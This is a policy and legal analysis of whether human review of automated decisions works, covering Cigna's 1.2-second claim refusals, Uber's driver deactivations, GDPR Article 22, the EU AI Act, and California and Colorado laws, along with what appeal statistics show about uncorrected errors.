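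Quick refusals were routine at the American health insurer Cigna. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a Cigna system called PXDX, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. It lists the illnesses for which Cigna accepts each test or treatment. When a claim doesn't match the list, the software marks it for refusal and sends it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Many states require such a review before an insurer refuses payment on medical grounds.

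Company records showed that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told reporters. Former employees said that the doctors signed refusals in batches without seeing patient records.

The savings depended on this speed. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected to refuse more than 17,800 extra claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a claim. Former executives said that an ordinary refusal, with a nurse and a doctor reading the file, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. At that cost, a careful review would have been more expensive than paying the claim, so refusing these claims saved money only if nobody read them.

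Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built PXDX to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the review takes place after treatment, so a refusal denies payment rather than care. The company declined to give further details. Alan Muney, the former executive who developed PXDX, defended it as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna was entitled to refuse.

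Many of Cigna's 300,000 refusals could have been correct, because the list behind them might be medically sound even though 1.2 seconds is too short for a real review. Nobody outside the company knows how many were mistakes, but at least one was. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nicholas van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. Few patients go that far, and Cigna itself expected only 5% of people to appeal.

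In recruitment, human review can be thorough for some candidates and empty for others. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), looked at employers who use software to score job applicants. According to its *Meaningful human involvement* (2026), the evidence suggested that most of them were using the tools to make solely automated decisions. These employers thought the software only supported their decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and chose who went through.

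The ICO illustrates this with a hiring manager who uses a tool that rates candidates red, amber or green. She is trained to review everybody and can open each candidate's answers. But there are many applicants, so she reads the green ones, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. Her decisions about whom to interview are real human decisions, but her rejections are automated ones, even though she clicked the button.

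In DWP's advances model, by contrast, staff review the possible refusals. The employer's arrangement puts human review where it least helps the people the software has misjudged. It is understandable, though, because a manager with one vacancy wants to find somebody good and will never notice a suitable candidate she missed among the reds.

The ICO did not measure how many of the rejected candidates deserved an interview, so its finding concerns the process, not the error rate. Most of the employers it spoke to seem to have believed that a person with access to the scores was enough, and the finding does not depend on their trying to deceive anyone. Some employers automate openly. The ICO cites a survey by the background-checking company Zinc in which 37% of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff said they automated rejections entirely.

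### A reviewer without authority

A reviewer may have the facts and the time but no power to change anything. In 2020, after the pandemic had stopped exams, the exams regulator Ofqual standardised school grades with an algorithm that drew on each school's past results. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, though some of those predictions may have been generous, so the lower grades were not necessarily all errors. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the EDPS points out that the group had no power to alter how the regulator applied the algorithm. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review it, Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

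The Michigan investigators may have had the same problem on a smaller scale. The agency routinely averaged wages over a quarter, and the published figures don't show whether an investigator who thought this unfair could have refused to do it. If she could not, more time with the file would have helped her only with other kinds of mistakes.

People could challenge a Robodebt decision at Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which had the power to overturn it. Tribunal members rejected income averaging in numerous cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. But each ruling settled only one person's debt, and the department kept using the method on everybody else, including people with the same kind of earnings who had never heard of the tribunal.

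## What does the law require of a human reviewer?

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer refuses it on medical grounds, yet Cigna's records show that its doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each refusal. A law that requires human review also needs to specify what the reviewer must do, or a signature may be enough to satisfy it.

Data protection and privacy laws in the EU, the UK and California restrict the decisions that software takes alone. The restrictions do not apply if a human reviewer genuinely takes the decision, so organisations have a reason to exaggerate how much their reviewers do. The EU's AI Act and a new Californian employment law instead require human oversight, even for systems that only advise.

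### Decisions that software takes alone

Article 22(1) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a benefit has a legal effect, and refusing a loan can affect a person just as seriously even if it leaves her legal position unchanged. The right does not cover decisions with lesser effects, such as which film to recommend.

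The Court of Justice of the EU treats Article 22(1) as a prohibition, so it protects people even if they never invoke it. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A human can therefore be involved before the decision, which takes it outside Article 22, or afterwards at the person's request, as a safeguard for an automated decision that the law allows.

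Europe's data protection regulators state in guidelines from 2018 that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The invented caseworker with three minutes per file can formally change a decision, but she never reaches the bank statements on page 14, so under the guidelines her refusals would probably count as solely automated.

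An organisation might also try to split the work, so that one company calculates a score and another formally decides. The Court of Justice considered such an arrangement in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency (C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and it gave her only a general outline, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that lenders made the decisions.

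The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders refused almost all consumer loan applications from people with low scores. The judges were worried about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. The applicant could then demand an explanation from the lender, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, but not from SCHUFA.

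The SCHUFA ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by having a person formally make the decision. If the benefits office bought its fraud scores from a provider and its staff refused nearly everyone the provider flagged, the provider might itself be taking automated decisions under Article 22, even with a caseworker's name on every letter. But the court gave no figure for how much reliance is too much. A high rate of agreement is also ambiguous evidence of overreliance, since careful reviewers would agree with nearly all of the flags if nearly all of them were right.

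Regulators have since used Article 22 against other automated scoring. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* reports that Austria's data protection authority ruled automated credit scoring indicators unlawful in September 2025. In August 2026, a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes.

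### Two looser versions

Britain inherited Article 22 from the EU and has since replaced it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

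The consequences of failing the test have changed more. A UK organisation can now make most significant decisions without a human, provided that it informs people and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A stricter rule still applies, mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. A UK employer that discovers its hiring manager has been approving automated rejections without properly reviewing them may therefore be able to keep the automation and add the safeguards. In the EU, the same employer would need one of the three exceptions.

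The ICO applies the test to each decision rather than to the reviewer's job. An employer therefore can't meet it by pointing to a hiring manager's training or her access to candidates' answers if she used neither when she rejected them.

California's new privacy regulations are more explicit about the reviewer. Taft's *Reminder* (2026), a summary by a law firm, explains that they cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. Businesses that use it for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027. A decision counts as human only if the reviewer:

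- knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- reviews and analyses the output along with any other relevant information
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If a reviewer meets all three conditions, the rules on automated decisions don't apply. Otherwise the business must tell people about the technology before using it, explain on request how it works, and usually let them opt out. One exception to the opt-out is for businesses that offer an appeal to a human, so a company may be able to choose whether to review every case or only those in which someone objects. The regulations cover decisions about financial services, housing, education, work and healthcare. They apply to businesses, so they wouldn't cover a public benefits office.

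California's conditions closely resemble the European guidelines. The Californian wording appears to be based on the idea that a good reviewer looks at the score and then questions it. A Californian business that hid the score from its reviewers, as DWP does, might therefore struggle to meet the first two conditions, because the reviewers could not interpret or analyse an output they never saw. The business could reply that a person who decides from the file alone exercises more judgment, and this seems right.

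### Uber's missing reviewers

On 21 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), announced that it had fined the ride-hailing company Uber €824,990,000. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 when it suspected fraud or when their customer ratings were too low. If the low ratings persisted, the deactivation became permanent. The AP found that these were fully automated decisions, which the GDPR prohibits, and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. The AP says Uber has stopped the violations.

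The case began when 171 drivers in France complained through a human rights organisation, and it moved to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there. CNIL, the French regulator that received the complaint, attributes the finding to "the complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process" (*Automated decisions*, 2026). The regulators considered the effect significant because a deactivated driver can't take rides and so can't earn.

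Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, gives two examples of what the software treated as fraud: taking an unnecessary detour to inflate the fare, and accepting a trip without intending to complete it. Both are accusations about what a driver did and why, so the driver's account matters. A driver might have taken a longer route because the police had closed a road or the passenger had asked to stop at a pharmacy.

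Uber has appealed the decision. It says that its policies include human review and let drivers dispute suspensions. It also says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivation. The AP maintains that software permanently removed some drivers with low ratings. A court can settle this factual dispute from Uber's records.

Uber's main reply about the temporary suspensions is that they were short. But if the software suspended a driver on Friday evening and an employee restored the account on Monday, no human decided to suspend the driver, who still lost a weekend's income. In a statement that PPC Land quotes, the AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." On that reading, a suspension by the software remains an automated decision even if an employee later reverses it.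 Uber's better argument may be that a very short suspension isn't significant enough for Article 22 to apply, although that depends on how long the suspensions lasted and how much the drivers lost.

Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, since it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and one ground for deactivation, while the decision covers incidents over five years, suspensions for suspected fraud, and the failure to inform drivers. Dividing the fine by 126, which gives about €6.5 million per driver, therefore overstates the amount per affected driver. The AP has not published the total number of drivers affected. It based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover, which PPC Land puts at about €44.5 billion in 2025. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of turnover, and this one is about 1.85%.

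No court has yet given a final ruling on the fine. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, courts had annulled, or companies were still challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines that regulators had announced.

### A reviewer who was only symbolic

The 2026 decision gives little guidance on how good a review has to be, because the AP found that there had been no review. An earlier Dutch case is more useful. Uber had notified drivers that it was deactivating their accounts for fraud, and WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes that there was no personal contact. *Uber judgment*, an analysis by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports that Uber told each driver who sued that the decision was final and that they could not get their account back.

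Uber argued that a human was involved in these decisions. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected that argument because, on the facts, the reviews were only a symbolic act, as Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports. The court found that Uber had violated the drivers' rights under the GDPR. It also ruled that trade secrecy did not justify withholding information that drivers needed to understand the algorithmic decisions.

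The ruling shows that a company can employ reviewers, write a procedure and record an approval on every case, and a court may still conclude that the software made the decision. But the finding that review was "symbolic" concerned one company's practice, so it doesn't establish how many minutes reviewers elsewhere need or how much of the file they must read.

The AP tried to be more specific in draft guidance released for consultation in March 2025. According to PPC Land, the draft requires reviewers to have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and to use it when a case warrants it. The second requirement is more demanding, because checking whether reviewers overrule the software when they should requires an independent way of knowing which outputs were wrong.

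### The attempt to loosen Article 22

While the AP was preparing its case against Uber, the European Commission proposed relaxing Article 22, the rule behind the case. The change was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law, which the Commission presented on 19 November 2025, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. PPC Land explains that the proposal would change Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. It would also state that organisations may fully automate a decision even if a human could have made it.

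At present, a driver can argue that an automated suspension isn't "necessary" for Uber's contract with him, because an employee could have checked the trip first. Under the proposal, that possibility would no longer defeat Uber's claim of necessity. PPC Land concludes that the legal analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different if the proposal had been law at the time. But Uber would still have needed to show that suspending the driver was necessary for the contract, and the proposal would not obviously have helped it against the finding that it kept drivers poorly informed.

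National governments, which negotiate EU laws through the Council, seem to have resisted the changes to Article 22. In February 2026 the presidency of the Council of the EU circulated a draft, the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the changes appeared to have been removed, and welcomed this.

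The Council agreed its formal negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and announced it in *Digital rulebook* (Council of the EU, 2026). Two summaries of that position, the Society for Computers and Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* and Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), describe its changes to the GDPR on matters such as pseudonymised data, scientific research and data breach reporting. Neither lists a change to Article 22. This is weak evidence that the February deletion survived, because short summaries of a long legal text leave out a lot.

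The European Parliament had not settled its own position by then. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations would begin once Parliament had done so. Parliament could revive the Commission's wording or strengthen the existing rule, so organisations have little reason yet to plan around a weaker Article 22.

### Making oversight compulsory

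Unlike the GDPR, the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk, even if a person makes every decision. High-risk uses include assessing eligibility for public benefits, selecting and managing workers, and scoring people's creditworthiness.

The Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider and the deployer. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The design must also let them disregard, override or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, to give them the support they need, and to monitor how the system operates.

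In the invented benefits office, the Act would require the system's provider to make the model's weakness with family transfers clear to the staff who oversee the system. The office would have to give those staff enough support to act on what they learned. A quota of 20 files an hour looks hard to reconcile with that duty, although the Act sets no minimum time per case.

The Act does not generally require a human to check every output. It comes closest with systems that identify people from biometric data, such as a face captured by a camera. Article 14 normally requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from such a system before anyone acts on it, but allows exceptions in policing, migration and border control.

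The AI Act's recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so the Act might not cover a scheme like Robodebt. Article 22 of the GDPR would still cover it, because that article applies to both written rules and learned models.

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the Council gave final approval to a postponement on 29 June 2026. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as benefits and recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Until then, Article 22 is the main source of human review requirements in the EU.

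California's new employment law, SB 947, covers fewer decisions but is more specific about what the reviewer has to find. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, a year after vetoing a broader bill, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the National Law Review, it applies when an employer uses a tool in disciplining or dismissing someone, whether the tool assists a human or replaces one. An employer may not rely solely on such a tool. If it relies "primarily" on one, it must have a human corroborate the decision.

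The reviewer corroborates the output using the data behind it or other relevant information, such as personnel files, samples of the employee's work, or interviews with witnesses. If she can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. This rule favours the employee when the reviewer is in doubt, whereas the invented benefits office made it easier to refuse a claim than to clear it.

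One weakness of SB 947 is that it lets a reviewer corroborate an output with the same data that produced it. A reviewer who does only that may confirm the software's mistakes, much as Michigan's investigators accepted averaged wages. The bill lets her use other information too, but doesn't seem to require it.

The law also leaves "primarily relies" undefined. Suppose a warehouse dismisses a worker after its software gives him a low productivity score and his supervisor adds one sentence agreeing. The employer might say it relied on the supervisor. But once someone shows that the employer used an automated system, the employer has to prove that it didn't primarily rely on the system, or that it followed the rules on review and notice. This gives a cautious employer a reason to treat borderline cases as covered and to keep records of what its reviewers did.

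Enforcement may be weaker than under the GDPR. The basic civil penalty is $500 per violation, although public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages and legal fees. Employees can't sue under SB 947 itself, but they may try to use a separate Californian statute that lets workers enforce the labour code. Unions can waive the new requirements in a collective agreement if it meets certain conditions, including protection against algorithmic discrimination.

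### One reviewer and 300 scores

A hypothetical delivery company employs couriers in Europe, Britain and California. Its software scores each courier for suspected time fraud. If the score is high and a reviewer approves, the company suspends the courier without pay. The reviewer approves 300 suspensions a day, including 30 of couriers who have done nothing wrong. She works seven and a half hours a day, so she has at most 90 seconds for each case.

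In one version of the job, the reviewer sees a name and a score and clicks "approve". In the other, the company has trained her, and she has the authority to reject any suspension. She reads and considers a one-page record of the courier's routes and deliveries before deciding. But the record doesn't show closed roads or broken lifts, and she tends to trust the score when in doubt, so she approves the same 300 suspensions, including the 30 mistakes.

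| Law | She looks only at the score | She reads each file and misses the same errors |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated, and unlawful unless an exception applies | Probably a human decision |
| UK law | Solely automated, but usually lawful with safeguards | Probably a human decision |
| California's privacy regulations | No human involvement, so couriers get notice, an explanation and usually an opt-out | Probably outside the rules on automated decisions |
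| SB 947 | Sole reliance, which the law forbids | Probably lawful if she corroborates each score and the couriers get written notice |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The company is probably in breach if it gives her no time or training to do more | The company probably complies |

No court has ruled on these facts, and some of the entries could change with the details. A European court might decide that 90 seconds on a single page was still symbolic, especially if the couriers had no chance to explain themselves. Under the AI Act, the provider could have met its obligations in both versions, because it supplied a working override and explained the system's limits. The company that set the workload would then be at fault.

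The laws are right to distinguish between the two versions, since the second reviewer could catch an error that appeared on the page. But 30 innocent couriers lose their pay every day in both. The second version also leaves them with fewer rights in some respects. In Britain and California, for example, a human has read the file, so they lose the safeguards that come with an automated decision.

Most of these tests concern the reviewer's powers, her knowledge and what she looks at. The company could satisfy them with a training certificate, a job description and a log of the files she opened, without showing how many wrong suspensions she stops. SB 947 comes closest to demanding proof, but employers have to prove that a review took place, not that it was accurate. The AI Act requires deployers to monitor how the system operates, which they could do without ever measuring their reviewers'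 errors.

The EDPS's definition of effective oversight is not a legal test, but applying it would reveal the problem because the definition depends on outcomes. Someone would have to re-examine a sample of the delivery company's suspensions without relying on the reviewer's verdicts, and would find that one in ten was wrong.

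## Does a right to contest get wrong decisions corrected?

If nobody at the delivery company re-examines its suspensions, the 30 innocent couriers have to get their own cases corrected. Each must find out that software scored him, understand why it flagged him, correct any errors in his record, reach a person who can change the outcome, and get a new decision that doesn't just repeat the old one. If four in five couriers got through each of these five steps, only about a third would complete them all (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%), so about 10 of the 30 would get their pay back.

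### Finding out

The GDPR requires organisations to tell people about solely automated decisions and the logic behind them. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, points out that an organisation can put a human somewhere in the process, claim that its decisions fall outside Article 22, and then not mention the software. If the human only rubber-stamps the software's output, the claim is false, but a rejected job applicant, for example, has no way to discover that. Levitina argues that organisations should always disclose the software and how much the human does. The AI Act will require part of this from December 2027, when deployers of the high-risk systems it lists must tell people about them even if the system only assists a human.

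Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaced the state's 2024 AI law and takes effect on 1 January 2027, is broader. It applies whenever software "materially influences" an important decision, so it also covers decision support. Deployers must give notice before they use the software, but a prominent public notice, such as a link near the application form, is enough, and many applicants will overlook it. The notice required after an adverse outcome is more useful. Within 30 days, the deployer must describe in plain language what it decided, what role the software played, and how to ask for a correction or a human review.

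Deployers can still argue that the software had no material influence. National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* reports that an October 2026 draft of Colorado's rules presumed material influence whenever the decision-maker saw a score and the decision matched it. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that some speakers at the public hearing that month objected to treating the output alone as evidence of influence. They have a point, since a careful reviewer often agrees with software that is right. But the deployer, unlike the applicant, knows how its staff work, so it makes sense for the deployer to have to prove that the software had no material influence.

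### Understanding the grounds

In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on how much explanation people can demand of automated decisions (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would be enough, because she could not understand or use either. The court suggested that the company could instead tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. If a company claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests case by case.

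The judges connected this right to Article 22(3), which lets people contest the automated decisions that the GDPR permits, because nobody can properly contest a decision without knowing the grounds for it. The benefits claimant whose brother was repaying a loan would know which bank statements to send if the office told her that her score would have been 0.20 instead of 0.97 without the monthly deposits. A list of the model's inputs, such as "income, age and account activity", would be accurate but useless to her. Levitina adds that, in practice, deployers and their reviewers may not understand the system well enough to explain it.

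Article 86 of the AI Act extends the right to an explanation to many decisions that a human formally takes. It applies when a deployer relies on one of the Act's listed high-risk systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes the decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But Article 86 doesn't entitle her to a reviewer or a new decision. Because it covers only high-risk systems, the postponement of the high-risk rules probably leaves it with little practical use before December 2027.

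In Colorado, a person can ask for the software's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used. Deployers may withhold trade secrets if they disclose that they are doing so, and they don't have to give explanations that would compromise fraud prevention programmes required by law. The fraud exception makes sense because someone who knows exactly which deposits trigger a flag can avoid making them. But a person accused of fraud has an unusually strong need to know the grounds.

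### Correcting the record and reaching a person

Colorado lets people correct inaccurate personal data behind an adverse decision, but the General Assembly excluded opinions, predictions and scores from that right. Under such a rule, the benefits claimant could make the office relabel her deposits as loan repayments but not change the score of 0.97 it had calculated from them. Unless somebody runs the software again or decides without it, the correction won't help her. At the October hearing, some speakers asked for more flexibility on correcting data and re-running decisions. The October draft would also have made deployers pause the adverse outcome during a correction where possible, which matters to someone who can't pay her rent while she waits.

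Colorado's right to human review applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable". According to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, the factors in the rules that the state adopted on 19 November 2026 include the potential harm to the person, the cost and technical feasibility of a review, and whether qualified staff are available. A company that declines a review must support its reasons with specific evidence.

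The staffing factor could reward companies for cutting qualified staff. A lender that replaced its loan officers with software could cite the resulting shortage. The potential harm should often outweigh this factor, because half an hour of an employee's time costs little compared with a wrongly refused mortgage. Much will depend on how the Attorney General weighs these factors.

Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that California lets a business offer an appeal to a human instead of an opt-out from automated decisions. An opt-out protects people from the software's mistakes before they lose anything, while an appeal helps only those who complete the steps leading up to it. A business that expects few appeals therefore has a financial reason to offer them instead of an opt-out.

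### Getting a fresh decision

Levitina notes that people have no influence over the quality of the human review they get under the GDPR. Article 22(3) doesn't explicitly require a human to hear the challenge, but she argues that one must, because it would make no sense for more software to make the final decision. A human can also repeat a mistake, as the second Cigna doctor did with Nicholas van Terheyden's blood test.

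At the Colorado hearing, speakers disagreed about whether to judge a review by its independence and quality or by whether the reviewer changes the outcome. Whether the outcome changes is a poor test, because a reviewer who upholds a correct refusal has done her job, and a company could pass by reversing a few refusals at random. Independence is a better test, but outsiders can't easily verify it when the reviewer works for the company whose decision she is checking.

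### A right that nobody can yet enforce

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has challenged Colorado's law in federal court. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a judge barred the state from investigating or penalising violations until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request to block the law. xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to make that request, which gives it until about 17 December. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) cautions that it may not file at all.

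The order protects companies from penalties for anything they do in that period, even if the state later wins. Only the Attorney General can enforce the new rights, because individuals can't sue over them. A company that ignores a request for human review in January 2027 might never face a penalty under this law. People still keep their rights under other laws, such as those against discrimination.

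Enforcement may be lenient even after the case ends. Until 2030, the Attorney General must give a company 60 days to fix a violation that he considers fixable, unless it was knowing or repeated. His department has also said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) complains in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise doesn't bind the department and leaves companies unable to plan. He asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties. Consumers also can't tell from the promise which refusals the state would act on.

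The law also largely exempts health insurers, so patients whose insurers refuse to pay must use other appeal procedures. These procedures provide some of the best figures on how often people contest a decision.

### What the appeal figures measure

Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the American public health insurance for older and disabled people. Its insurers require doctors to get approval before providing some types of care, and they must tell the government about refusals and appeals. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, analyses this data. In 2024 the insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5% of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those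 they reconsidered.

Appeals reversed about 380,000 refusals and left more than 3.7 million in place. Some insurers use AI to review requests, but the data don't record which decisions involved it, so the figures describe appeals against insurers in general.

People don't appeal at random, and those with strong cases may be more likely to do so. The reversal of about 80% of appealed refusals therefore doesn't show that 80% of all refusals were wrong. KFF points out that an insurer may also reverse a refusal because the doctor has sent a document missing from the original request. In that case, the first decision was reasonable given the documents the insurer had, although the patient still waited for care she was entitled to.

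A refusal may be wrong even if nobody appealed it. Suppose an organisation refuses 1,000 people and 100 of them appeal. It rightly reverses 80 of those refusals, and the other 20 were correct. The total number of wrong refusals is then 80 plus however many of the 900 unappealed refusals were wrong.

| Share of the 900 unappealed refusals that were wrong | Total errors in 1,000 refusals | Share of errors that appeals corrected |
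|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98 | 82% |
| 20% | 260 | 31% |
| 70% | 710 | 11% |

The overturn rate is 80% in every row, but the error rate ranges from about 10% to 71%. If a is the share of refusals that people appeal, r the share of appeals that succeed and w the share of unappealed refusals that are wrong, appeals correct ar / (ar + w(1 − a)) of the errors. With KFF's figures, and counting every reversal as a corrected error, that share is 84% if w is 2% and 34% if w is 20%. The insurers' reports contain no estimate of w, which would require re-examining a sample of refusals that nobody appealed.

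Michigan's unemployment agency reviewed fraud findings that claimants had not appealed and reversed about 70% of them. Software was involved in every finding, though it seems to have applied written rules rather than a learned model. Some of the people cleared may have been guilty, so the 70% isn't an exact error rate. Even so, an official who took the lack of an appeal as agreement would have been badly mistaken.

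### Who appeals

Appeal rates differ widely between insurers. People contested 1.6% of refusals at Kaiser, which generally runs its own hospitals, and 19.9% at CVS Health. The insurers' members may differ, but a gap this large suggests that appeal rates also depend on the types of care refused and how easy it is to appeal, not only on patients' determination.

Government-run Medicare requires prior approval for far fewer services. In 2022, 19.6% of its refusals for non-emergency ambulance transport were appealed, and 26.3% of those appeals succeeded. For certain medical equipment, only 1.5% of refusals were appealed, but 63.9% of the appeals succeeded. This is consistent with people contesting only their best cases when appealing is difficult or the stakes are low. But among insurers, Kaiser had both the lowest appeal rate and the lowest success rate, 51.0%, so a low appeal rate doesn't reliably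 mean that only the strongest cases are appealed.

Patients also have a doctor who has already ordered the care, understands the medical grounds for it and can supply the missing record. Most people facing an automated decision have no such help. A rejected job applicant, for example, has nobody in this role and may never learn what the software got wrong. If only about one refusal of care in nine leads to an appeal when a doctor can help, the share for job rejections is probably lower.

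Huq's objection that wealth and education help determine who appeals is therefore serious, but it is partly an objection to difficult procedures. A refusal letter could state the main reason, name the document that would change the result and include a reply form. These changes would help a claimant who has never written to an official more than one who can hire a lawyer.

### Contesting as a right in itself

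In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue that the United States should give individuals a right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process. They observe that American proposals mostly focused on regulating whole systems in advance, and they want an individual right as well. This is partly because people can correct errors in their own cases, and partly because due process protects people's dignity and their standing to answer decisions made about them. If the right also exists to protect dignity and standing, a low correction rate is a reason to improve the procedure rather than abolish it.

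Kaminski and Urban classify contest procedures by whether the law spells out the procedure in detail or sets only a broad standard, and by whether it guarantees just a process or also defines the grounds on which the person should win. Article 22(3) of the GDPR is at the weaker end of both scales. It lets a person contest a decision but sets no deadline, form of hearing or test for success.

American law on credit card billing errors, one of their comparisons, is much more specific. It defines what counts as a billing error, gives the card company deadlines for acknowledging and resolving a complaint, and stops it from collecting the disputed amount in the meantime. A cardholder knows what she has to show, and the company gains nothing by delaying. Contesting a fraud score is harder, because a wrong score has no agreed definition. But a benefits office could still adopt the deadlines and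 keep paying the claimant while it investigates.

The dignity argument, that people value a right to appeal for its own sake, still depends on somebody reading the appeal and being willing to act on it. If a company routinely ignores what people write, the appeal is only a formality, and going through it may feel worse than having no appeal at all.

### What a deployer can learn from appeals

Appeals can also help people who never make one, if staff use them to find similar errors. In the example of 1,000 refusals, 180 of the 900 that nobody contested were wrong. A member of staff might read the 80 successful appeals and find that in most of them the software had mistaken family transfers for wages. If she then searched the other 900 files for similar transfers, reopened 120 cases and found that 100 were wrong, the organisation would have corrected 180 of its 260 errors (69%), up from 80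 (31%), without another appeal.

Contesting a decision works only for faults that people can see and prove from their own circumstances. A parent in the Dutch childcare affair could show that she had signed a contract, but she would have needed an audit to show that her nationality had raised her score.

Treating silence as agreement can also make the software worse. If the organisation retrains its model on past decisions and counts every unappealed refusal as correct, the training data will include 180 mistakes labelled as correct.

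The deployer also has to be willing to act on the information. The Australian government was unwilling to do so when tribunal members kept rejecting Robodebt's income averaging.

Publishing appeal results would make a pattern of wrong decisions harder to ignore. From 2028, Colorado's Attorney General must report every year on enforcement actions and on the chances he gave companies to fix violations, but those reports won't show how many people asked for a review or won one. Medicare Advantage insurers report appeals and their outcomes, but not yet by type of service. Outsiders therefore can't see whether, for example, refusals of nursing home stays are overturned on appeal more often than refusals of scans. The government is testing more detailed reports in 2026 and expects to require them from all plans in 2027.

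## Does human review make people trust automated decisions, and should it?

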